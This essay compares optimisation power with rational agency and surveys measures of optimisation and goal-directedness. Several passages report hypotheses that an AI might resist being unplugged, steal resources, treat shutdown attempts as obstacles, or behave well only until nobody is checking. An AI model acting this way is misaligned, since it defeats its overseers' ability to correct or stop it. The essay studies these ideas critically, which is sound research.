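# Optimisation power and rational agency

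## Getting results and acting rationally: the two ideas

Optimisation power is how strongly a process pushes events towards a particular kind of outcome. Rational agency is the capacity to choose and act in a way that makes sense, given what one wants and believes, or given the reasons there are. The two tend to go together in everyday life, since people who think well about what they want are more likely to get it, but one can exist without the other.

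Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player. It examines a very large number of possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that scores best. A human opponent cannot predict which moves it will play, but can be nearly certain that it will win.

A population of pale moths lives in a wood where soot has darkened the tree trunks. Birds find the palest moths first, so darker moths live longer and leave more offspring. After enough generations, most of the population matches the bark. No moth worked out that darker colouring would help, and the birds were not trying to change the population.

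A woman has fourteen flats to view. The second is light, quiet, within her budget and twenty minutes from her new job. She takes it and cancels the other twelve viewings, knowing that one of those flats may well have been better.

The chess program and the moth population both reliably reach results that few alternatives could match. The woman does not try to reach such results, yet she is the one most people would call rational without hesitation.

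### Preferences, utility and gaps

Each of these cases involves a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Decision theorists, who study the reasoning behind choices, call such a ranking a preference ordering. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers one option to another when she takes it to be more desirable or more worthy of choice, and her preference ordering collects all these comparisons. The standard theory requires the ordering to be complete, meaning that for any two options she ranks one at least as high as the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.

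The word "preference" has different meanings. Many economists use it to summarise what someone chooses or would choose, while most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. A chess program has preferences in the economists' sense, since it picks lines that lead to wins over lines that lead to draws, but that doesn't settle whether it judges anything. In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses the word even more broadly. He writes of a process's "implicit or explicit preference ordering", and he means to include natural selection. In this sense, an observer can rank moths from conspicuous to well hidden and watch the population move up the ranking, without deciding whether anything judges the hidden moths to be better.

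A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent finds more desirable. The agent's preferences need not have anything to do with pleasure or money. If a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because so far only the order matters.

Knowing the order of outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of 0 and 5. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged but increases the second average to 5, which favours the second gamble. The choice between the gambles therefore depends on which numbers were arbitrarily used to represent the same order.

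Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved this by using gambles to fix the distances between the numbers. Offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she does not mind which she gets. Say this happens when the lottery gives three chances in four of Cardiff. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the lottery is the average of the two utilities, each weighted by its probability:

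(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4

Since she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4. If she had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If the chance of Cardiff rises to nine in ten, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.9 on the original scale, and she should prefer it to Bangkok. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the slogan of expected utility theory is that "rational agents maximize expected utility".

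All this assumes that she can compare any two options. Someone has incomplete preferences when her ranking has gaps, meaning pairs of options where she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to the age of sixty. Someone who regarded these as equally good should prefer the first if a third person also learned to read, but someone with a gap may still prefer neither.

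Orthodox theory rules out such gaps. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 already thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Many philosophers agree, because they think rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but does not require her to make one about every pair of options.

### Optimising processes and agents

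An optimising process is anything that reliably, and not just by luck, moves a situation towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering, whether or not it thinks. In the discussion under his post, Yudkowsky describes such a process as something that "squeezes the future into a particular region" from a range of starting conditions, so that the outcome is easier to understand than the path to it. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A player facing Deep Blue could predict its victory more easily than any of its moves. With a billiard table, by contrast, one normally has to follow all the collisions to know where the balls will stop. The smaller the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, the greater its optimisation power.

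Nothing in that definition mentions what goes on inside the process or what its behaviour depends on. Definitions of agency do. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions came to have different effects. They contrast a rock with a firm. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so that no other object could stop the water better, but it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. So the firm is an agent and the rock is not. (The rock is no optimising process either, since it hit on one good result by luck and would not find its way to another.)

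*Discovering Agents* does not include consciousness in its definition of an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) applies the same definition to current AI systems under the name "functional agency". Decision theorists usually mean something richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an agent as an entity, usually an individual person, capable of deliberation and action. The woman with the flat meets both definitions. A system that does not deliberate could still meet the causal definition, provided it would act differently if its actions had different effects.

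An agent need not be rational. The firm would still be responding to the news about its customers if it raised its price when it should have cut it. Rational agency adds a standard that the agent's attitudes or choices must meet, and philosophers disagree about whether that standard is coherence, sound reasoning or responsiveness to good reasons.

### Two questions and four combinations

Does strong optimisation show that a system is a rational agent? And must a rational agent optimise? A "yes" to one question leaves the other open. Even if the slogan is right that every rational agent maximises expected utility, it would not follow that everything that maximises is a rational agent, just as the fact that surgeons wash their hands does not make everyone who does so a surgeon.

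Both questions would be trivial if any behaviour counted as optimisation. The economist Robin Hanson raised the worry under Yudkowsky's post that, without some limit on the preferences we may attribute, we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences. We could say, for example, that a rock prefers to stay where it is. Yudkowsky replied that attributing preferences is justified when it lets an observer predict outcomes in advance, or at least be more surprised by some than by others. That seems a fair minimum. By this test, we can attribute an objective to the chess program but not to the rock, though it remains open whether the chess program is an agent.

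A thing can optimise and be rational, do only one of these, or do neither. A courier who plans her deliveries, hears that a bridge has closed and replans so that she loses only ten minutes is doing both. A lawn that someone mows every Saturday is an optimising process with no reasoning in it. Whatever seeds blow in, daisies and other low plants take over within a few summers, because the mower cuts anything tall before it can set seed. The gardener presumably reasons, but isn't trying to grow daisies. The woman who took the second flat acted rationally but did little optimising. A man who is late for work and searches the same coat pocket for his keys for the fifth time is doing neither.

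The flat is the case open to dispute. Viewings take up evenings, and a defender of the slogan can say that the woman did maximise, if we count the evenings. But she made no such calculation, and may not have known what the remaining flats were like or how much another evening was worth to her. She also did some optimising, since most flats in the city would have suited her worse. Optimisation comes in degrees, and rationality probably does too, so many real cases fall between the four.

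### Why AI researchers care

Arguments about powerful AI often move from a system that achieves its objective to one that reasons and chooses like an ideal agent. Chess programs are a common starting point. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) imagines a "rational chess robot" whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot cannot win any more games once someone unplugs it, so if it maximises expected utility, it will act to prevent that. It will also try to get computing power and money for chess tutors, and its utility function does not penalise stealing them. This reasoning seems sound for the robot Omohundro describes, but it relies on a utility function that ranks whole futures of the world, and a system can be good at chess without one. Stockfish, for example, plays better than any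 human, but its search does not consider whether someone might unplug it.

A more careful version appears in *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects human extinction if companies build superintelligent AI with current methods. *The Problem* calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has human-like desires. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, never goes easy on an opponent, and it switches to another plan when the opponent blocks one. *The Problem* argues that long tasks in a surprising world require the same persistence, and that a highly capable system that has it will treat people who try to shut it down or change its goals as obstacles.

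A reply, *Chess bots do not have goals*, rejects the illustration. A chess program does not seek out extra games, bait weaker opponents or react when someone makes an illegal move. Many different utility functions would recommend the same legal chess moves, and only a narrow subset of them would produce behaviour that looked like trying to win if the system could act in the wider world. A member of MIRI's staff answered in the comments that chess programs do pursue goals, and that they are safe because they have so few possible outputs. On this account, chess shows that a machine can pursue one end through a long series of moves. That is a reasonable use of the example, but expecting the same relentlessness outside the game requires a separate argument.

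One argument is that advanced systems will become coherent because incoherence works against their own goals. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) claims that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes a common form of the argument. In that form, an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue strategies that are worse, by its own lights, than others open to it, and a sufficiently advanced system will not do that. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that there will be some pressure towards coherence, with no guarantee that systems will become coherent.

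Other writers assume less about how rational a system must be. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He points out that a system could fall short of more demanding standards of rationality and still strongly influence the world. Yudkowsky thinks the concept of a powerful optimisation process is enough for discussing harm on a global scale, because a machine whose outputs kill everyone is no less deadly if it is "not really intelligent". If he is right, at least some fears about AI do not require a rational agent, though Omohundro's prediction about the plug seems to require something close to one.

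## How optimisation power is measured

A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible codes and opens on one of them. Whoever dials the right code has hit a target that a random choice would hit once in 10,000 tries. Yudkowsky proposed using this kind of improbability to measure optimisation power. Take the outcome that the process reached and count all the outcomes that rank at least as high, including that one. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes. Since the fractions soon become tiny, take the logarithm to base 2 and reverse its sign:

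optimisation power = −log2(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. One bit means reaching the best half of the outcomes, two bits the best quarter, and twenty bits roughly the best millionth. Opening the lock scores log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, because only one of the 10,000 codes opens it. A wrong code scores zero, because all 10,000 codes do at least as well as leaving the lock shut. Outcomes can also rank between best and worst. For example, the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good.

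Probabilities multiply across independent tasks, so bits add. Opening two such locks scores 26.6 bits. A chess program therefore has a higher total score after winning a hundred games than after winning ten, even if it plays no better. A fair comparison between two systems has to give them the same number of tasks.

### Luck and steering

A single result cannot show whether someone knew the code or guessed it. A thief who opens the lock by dialling one code at random hits the same target as the owner, who knows the code, so both score 13.3 bits.

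An average score can distinguish a lock's owner from a thief who guesses the code. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the power of an action as the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action is to produce each one. The owner opens the lock every time, so she averages 13.3 bits. The thief opens it once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise scores zero, so he averages 13.3 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0013 bits. An observer who does not know these probabilities has to estimate them from many trials, with a different lock each time so that a thief who guesses one code cannot reuse it.

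Pure chance can average well above zero. If eight outcomes are strictly ranked, a random pick averages about 1.1 bits, because every pick except the worst scores above zero. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to that post, points out that only a process certain to end at the worst outcome averages zero. A small positive average therefore can't be taken as a sign of steering without first working out what chance alone would score.

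### What the score depends on

A preference attributed to a process has to help predict events. Otherwise, anyone could claim that some mind wanted the exact result of thirty coin flips and exerted 30 bits of optimisation power to get it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating a process's preference and power shorten the description of what happens. A preference for one exact sequence of flips fails this test because stating it takes as long as listing the flips.

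The ordering also can't contain cycles. Yudkowsky mentions that in evolution one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. A population that goes through this cycle keeps changing, but there is no ranking in which every change moves it up.

The score also depends on which possibilities are counted. Opening the lock scores 13.3 bits if we count codes, but only 1 bit if we count two outcomes, open and shut. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Hardly any arrangements of its atoms would make a car, so the Corolla scores extremely high among all those arrangements. It scores much lower among working vehicles made from the same atoms. Some of those vehicles would be faster or safer, so he calls the Corolla optimised but not optimal.

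Counting also assumes that every outcome would be equally likely if nothing were optimising. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a baseline, written p, which gives each outcome its probability in the absence of the action under study:

OP(x) = −log2 Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y at least as good as x

Suppose everyone in town uses a birthday as their code. There are 366 possible birthdays, including 29 February, so a random one has a 1 in 366 chance of opening the lock, and the score for opening it falls to about 8.5 bits. The same action on the same lock, with the same code, gets yet another score if we compare the result with what happens when nobody touches the lock. If the catch slips on one night in a million, the score is 19.9 bits, and if it never slips, the score is infinite.

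None of these baselines is the correct one, and a commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right one is most of the problem. The baseline should reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to write it down we must already know how hard it is in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Another commenter worried that an observer who understood an optimiser completely would never be surprised by it, and so would have to score it at zero. But the relevant surprise is what the observer would feel on the assumption that no optimiser was present. The owner's husband knows that she will open the lock, and he can still ask how often random dialling would have opened it.

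### What the score leaves out

*Measuring Optimization Power* describes a hypothetical switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly counts as one bit of optimisation power, while opening a bicycle lock counts as thirteen.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made a related complaint in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). He thought the definition was not fully rigorous because it leaves "random try" undefined. He also objected that it measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He wrote that an AI "is not one to fear" if its answer is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human answer but only slightly better.

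Several commenters thought this counted in the measure's favour. Suppose half of all solutions to some problem achieve at least 99 per cent of the greatest possible value. One bit of optimisation achieves that much, and another hundred bits can add at most the remaining 1 per cent. On their view, a measure of optimisation should show that the AI has searched very far for very little gain. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but it does not answer Armstrong's point about fear, because we cannot tell from the score alone whether the rarest outcomes are far better than the common ones, or far worse for everyone else.

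The measure also ignores the time and other resources a search uses. A thief who has all night can try every code. At three seconds each, all 10,000 take a little over eight hours, so he is certain to open the lock and averages the same 13.3 bits as the owner, who opens it in three seconds. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that exhaustive search, the most mindless method there is, therefore gets the highest possible score. Armstrong replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. If someone will smash an AI within the year, and it spends that time on a fruitless search, it scores zero. Similarly, a thief who expects the owner back in ten minutes can try only 200 codes, which gives him a 2 per cent chance of success and an average of about 0.27 bits. A deadline therefore makes the measure account for time, but it also means that exhaustive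 search can be scored only for a given amount of time.

Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence separately, as optimisation power divided by the resources used. He calls evolution stupid by human standards because it took millions of species and vast amounts of time to produce a butterfly, although human engineers still cannot build one.

Even with equal resources, equal scores can reflect very different abilities. One of Armstrong's commenters compared finding the number that must be added to a given number to reach a given total with finding a combination of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true. If each task has a billion possible answers and only one is right, each solution scores 29.9 bits. A pocket calculator can do the first task by subtraction, but nobody knows a method for the second that stays fast as the formulas grow. A machine that had such a method could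 solve a vast range of problems in planning and design.

After researchers wrote a program that plays draughts without ever making a losing mistake, a commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that if its moves follow as mechanically as water runs downhill, playing draughts takes no optimisation power. Others disagreed, and they seem to be right. The score compares the result of the game with the results that random play would produce, and discovering how to play perfectly doesn't change that comparison. On this measure, the perfect program is the strongest possible optimiser for draughts, though perhaps not the most efficient.

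How impressed people are does change. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from optimisation power. From the programmers' point of view Deep Blue was one achievement, even though the machine had to find good moves afresh in every game. Another commenter asked him to compare two kinds of string made of ten million zeros and ones. Only two such strings alternate perfectly, so producing one of them scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings encode a pleasant song, so a song scores less, yet composing a good song is hard and a few lines of code can write the alternating string. Yudkowsky answered that alternation looks easy because a human being sees the short program at once. Someone who had to try strings at random, and was told only "yes" or "no", would find a song sooner. He is right, but this means that bits measure difficulty for a blind searcher, and hardly anything that solves problems in practice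 searches blindly.

### Putting utilities into the score

Because the score uses only the order of outcomes, it can be higher for the worse of two options. Suppose a market gardener's crop is equally likely to fail, do decently or do superbly if she does nothing special, and these outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Careful planting guarantees the decent crop, while a new variety is equally likely to fail or do superbly.

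Careful planting has an expected utility of 3 and the risky variety has 2. In bits, a decent crop scores −log2(2/3), or 0.58, and a superb crop scores log2(3), or 1.58. The risky variety produces a superb crop half the time, so it averages 0.79 and scores higher than careful planting despite its lower expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* uses these same numbers to show that the original measure does not track expected utility.

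*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair this by weighting each outcome by how far its utility, u, exceeds that of the worst outcome, w:

OP(x) = −log2 [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over all y ]

The fraction is the share of the baseline's expected utility, above the minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as x. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so it is an advantage that this formula gives the same answer whichever we choose. But it gives the gardener's decent crop no bits. Failure is the worst outcome and contributes nothing to the total, so the other two crops account for all of it and the fraction is 1.

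The post instead rejects the formula because the score depends on the worst outcome even when that outcome cannot happen. It claims that adding an impossible and terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but this is incorrect. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the decent crop's score from 0 to 0.58 bits, almost exactly what the original measure gave. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the differences between the real crops matter less, and the new measure approaches the original one. The objection still holds, though, because an event with no chance of occurring should not affect the score.

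Another proposal in the same post comes from the researcher John Wentworth. It gives every outcome a target probability that rises with its utility:

q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y), summed over all outcomes y

An action then scores well if its outcomes have short labels on average, in a code that gives the shortest labels to the outcomes with the highest q. The average label length is −Σ p_a(x) log2 q(x), where p_a(x) is the probability that the action leads to x. This equals a constant minus expected utility. Careful planting has one more unit of expected utility than the risky variety, so its average label is exactly one bit shorter. Multiplying all the utilities by ten would increase the difference to ten bits without changing the gardener's preferences.

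In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Alex Altair looked for a formula based on how fast expected utility rises. His suggestion can be adapted to compare an action with a baseline by dividing the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. The gardener's baseline is 7/3, so careful planting scores (3 − 7/3) ÷ 7/3, or 0.29. Adding 10 to every utility lowers the score to 0.05, which is a flaw because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary.

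These failures have a common cause. *Optimisation Measures* lists the properties a good utility-based score should have. The score should not jump when its inputs change slightly, and it should not depend on the zero or the unit of utility. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same and higher when expected utility is higher. An action's score should be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. *Optimisation Measures* proves that any score with all these properties is just expected utility, with some choice of zero and unit.

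Something has to go, and the researcher Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the averaging. He asks how much one would have to disturb the baseline, at the least, to do as well as the action does:

OP(a) = the smallest D(p‖p′) among all p′ with at least as much expected utility as action a

D(p‖p′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log2(p(x)/p′(x)), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For careful planting, the smallest departure that raises expected utility to 3 is 0.14 bits, which halves the chance of failure to 1/6 and raises the chance of a superb crop to 1/2. The risky variety does worse than the baseline and gets a negative score from a companion formula. Garrabrant's measure thus ranks the two plans correctly, but it has an odd result of its own, because it gives the lock's owner an infinite score if she never misdials.

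It may be better not to merge the two quantities at all, since rarity and value are different things and both are worth knowing. *Measuring Optimization Power* already has a way of using them side by side. If we know the utilities and the probabilities, we can rank plans instead of outcomes, and ask what share of all possible plans has at least as much expected utility as the one chosen. (Quantilisers, a proposed design for safer AI, fix that share in advance and pick at random from within it.)

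### Systems that return to a target

All these scores are based on where a process ends up. In 2020 Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, proposed a definition based on how it gets there. Flint defined an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target states from any starting point within a much larger set, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. Flint's main test is robustness, while Yudkowsky's is the improbability of the result.

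A ball in a valley passes the test. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and it rolls back if someone kicks it halfway up again. A tree also passes. Seeds that land in many different spots grow into much the same mature shape, and a young tree that loses a branch puts out new growth. Enough damage will stop either of them, as when a bulldozer carries the ball into the next valley or digs up the tree, but that only shows where the larger set ends.

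A bottle cap fails this test, although it would do well on Yudkowsky's measure because it keeps the water inside the bottle, which is a very small share of the places the water could be. The water was in the bottle from the start, and if it spills onto the floor, the cap does nothing to bring it back. A satellite orbiting the Earth also keeps to a narrow path for years without tending towards it. If debris knocks it, it follows a slightly different orbit and never returns to the old one, unless it has thrusters and a program that corrects its course.

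So, unlike the bit score, the definition separates pulling a situation towards a target from holding it there. But the definition is hard to apply to a program that finds the highest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step. This is clearly optimisation, but the program does not approach the answer gradually, and there is no process to disturb along the way.

A deeper difficulty is that the definition does not say what makes a set of states small. Milk stirred into a cup of tea spreads evenly wherever it is poured in, and so does another splash added later. If we describe the cup by how milky each part of it is, the even mixture is a single pattern out of countless possible ones, so the tea is an optimising system. If we describe it by the position of every molecule, almost every arrangement looks evenly mixed, so the target set is nearly the whole space and the tea is not an optimising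 system.

Using the most detailed description doesn't settle the matter either, because in classical physics the full set of microscopic states open to an isolated system never shrinks. As the ball comes to rest, it warms the ground, and the molecules there can take up the extra energy in a great many ways. *Measuring Optimization Power* makes the same point about the switch that saves the world. Forcing the switch into the right position without knowing how it was set releases at least a little waste heat, and we call the result an improvement because we care about the switch and not the heat. Like the bit score, Flint's definition therefore requires a decision about which differences between outcomes count.

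### From the score to the mechanism

A high average score, against a baseline chosen in advance, is good evidence that the results are not due to luck alone. *Measuring Optimization Power* treats highly optimised events as strong evidence of optimising processes behind them. A commenter corrected this by pointing out that we have to compare how likely the result is with and without an optimiser. Suppose that any optimiser in the area would be sure to reach at least 100 bits, and we observe a result worth 10. A result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimiser would never have done so badly, so the result is evidence against an optimiser being present.

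Even good evidence shows only that something connects the outcome to the ordering. The owner of the lock remembers that the code is 4071. A gadget clamped to the dial turns it to 4071 every evening because someone built it to. The patient thief tries every code until one works. All three average 13.3 bits if they have the whole night. The score also doesn't show whether a process tries many candidates or steers a single course of events, which matters for deciding what counts as an agent.

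Changing the lock's code from 4071 to 2958 shows the difference between the gadget, the thief and the owner. The gadget still dials 4071, so it fails. The thief still has the lock open by morning. The owner fails until somebody tells her the new code, and then she opens the lock at the first attempt.

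## When an optimising system counts as an agent

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that the word "optimiser" conflates two kinds of process, selection and control. He would call it selection when a thief tries a code on a lock, sees that it fails and tries the next one. He would call it control when a woman drives home through fog, because she can take only one road, learns only what lies along it, and has to carry on from wherever a wrong turn leaves her.

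A selection process produces candidates, gets feedback on each and then keeps one. Trying one candidate doesn't make the others better or worse, and only the final choice matters. A control process produces a single course of events. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which gets partial feedback from its sensors during the flight and full feedback only when it hits or misses. Each turn it makes changes which turns it can make later.

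Demski admits that the boundary between selection and control is hard to draw. The quality of the feedback does not determine it, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still only a controller. Whether earlier choices affect later ones does not determine it either. A gambler choosing among a row of slot machines with fixed odds does not change those odds, yet Demski counts this as a control problem because the gambler loses money on every bad pull. Evolution does not seem to fit the suggestion that every step counts in control and only the end result counts in selection. It has no trial runs, yet Demski is sure that it is selection. He ends by wondering whether the two words describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

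### Scoring a path against paths nobody took

The score in bits suits selection well. The thief has 10,000 possible codes, he actually dials wrong ones, and anyone can check that they fail.

A controller is harder to score because its score depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a thermostat keeps a hall within a degree of 20°C throughout an eight-hour winter night. The heater is either on or off for each hour, and only one of the 256 possible patterns would have kept the hall in that range. The thermostat scores 8 bits compared with random switching, but only 1 bit compared with a resident who would have run the heater by hand and succeeded half the time.

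Only one of these nights took place, so to score the thermostat we have to estimate what would have happened on the others. That requires a model of the house, the weather and whatever would have controlled the heater. The objective may be uncertain too. Demski points out that a controller need not have its objective written down inside it, so an observer has to infer one or choose one to measure against.

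A chess program controls the course of a game by selecting among moves, so it can be judged in two ways. It does well as a selector if it finds the move that its own evaluation ranks highest, and as a controller if it wins. A program that badly overvalues knights could find its top-ranked move every time and still lose to a decent club player.

### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski arranges five things roughly in order of how much they resemble an agent. A bottle cap does its job without sensing or moving anything. A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a rule that connects them, so it corrects departures from a target. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat. It achieves difficult things in a changing environment, but an observer could not find its target in any one place inside it. A guided missile may have a simple model of the world that tracks its target's position,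 though Demski supposes, without being sure, that it calculates its course from a formula rather than by comparing alternatives. A chess program compares a great many alternatives before each move.

Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, but he doesn't say where. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, whose 2019 work on learned optimisation prompted his post, set the threshold for optimisers at the chess program. On their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. The missile doesn't qualify because it does not search. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, and they attribute its success to people having optimised it to hold water.

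This definition of an optimiser is much narrower than that of an optimising process, and behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system meets it. Two chess machines could always play the same moves, even if one searches for them and the other looks them up in a huge prebuilt table. Only the machine that searches is an optimiser in this sense.

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about trained AI systems that might run their own searches in pursuit of objectives their developers never intended. The narrow definition suits that concern because a search can turn up a plan nobody foresaw, including one to behave well until nobody is checking. Demski objects that the definition leaves out powerful systems that resemble plants. Such a system might push hard towards a bad outcome without ever comparing two plans, and the results could be severe even though it would not plot a betrayal.

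### Judging from the outside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test that does not require inspecting a system's internal workings. We may treat a system as having beliefs and goals if doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance, an alternative to predicting from the system's physics or design. The stance is very useful for the chess engine Stockfish, whose wins are easier to predict than its moves. It adds little for a working thermostat, because the rule "on below 20, off above" already predicts everything the switch does.

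Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, takes Dennett's idea to mean that calling something an agent is a choice of predictive model. He discusses a slime mould, a single cell without a nervous system that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist can model each stretch of its tubes as drifting towards a set density and towards the density of its neighbours, like a network of thermostats. A developmental biologist treats regions of the cell as pursuing local goals and expects them to adapt to new disturbances. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that the mould is an agent, because it has no memory system or representation of a goal, and would predict that it only reacts to the chemicals around it.

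According to Hallgren, each model predicts well in some settings, and none is simply wrong. That may be so, but the biologist and the cognitive scientist make different predictions about how the slime mould will respond to a new kind of disturbance, and an experiment could show which of them is right. The choice of stance can therefore depend on evidence as well as academic training.

The causal test that Kenton and colleagues propose builds such experiments into the definition. Would the system change its policy if its actions had different effects? Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times in ten and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose three times in four and slides the other way once in four. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

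(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, and give it enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese should start heading left, away from where the cheese usually is. If it does, it passes.

Further changes can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenters can also stop its choices from affecting where it goes. The mouse should then stop adjusting altogether, and if it doesn't, something else is causing the changes in its behaviour.

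Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on what the experimenters include in their model. If they record the mouse's position and leave out the cheese, the procedure will identify the position as the goal.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The causal test determines only whether a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, so they returned to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it predicts behaviour. They also objected that the same mouse can be described with or without the special variables the causal test needs, and that the test finds an agent only in the description that includes them.

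Their method starts from a candidate utility function, U, and measures how well it predicts a system's choices compared with random guessing. A system can pursue a goal without always picking the best option, so for every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, these policies choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is zero, every option is equally likely. As β rises, the best option becomes more likely, and as β falls below zero, the worst one does.

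The score is that of the model policy that predicts best:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ], summed over every decision D

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π is the system's actual policy, π′ is a model policy, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over what the system does under π. The logarithms are natural.

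Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The model policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour has a β of about 0.69 and gives an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, while choosing at random gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1.

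The score does not depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. It is zero for random behaviour and for any outcome that the system cannot affect.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated grid where a program has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 18.9 when they widened the goal to four squares. More ways of moving now led to success, so success was weaker evidence of aiming for the goal. They also had an algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, and that score stayed above 30 throughout because the policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those.

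Random errors lowered the score sharply. A policy that moved at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 with respect to the environment's own reward. The model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but these random moves were as likely at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else, which may explain the drop.

The choice of variables matters here too. If a system's own actions can count as its goal, then any system that never acts randomly is maximally directed towards that goal. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

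### The thermostat with a cooler

The thermostat in the hall turns an appliance on below 20°C and off above that. One winter evening, someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The hall drops to 19°C, the thermostat turns the cooler on, and the hall gets colder, so the cooler stays on all night.

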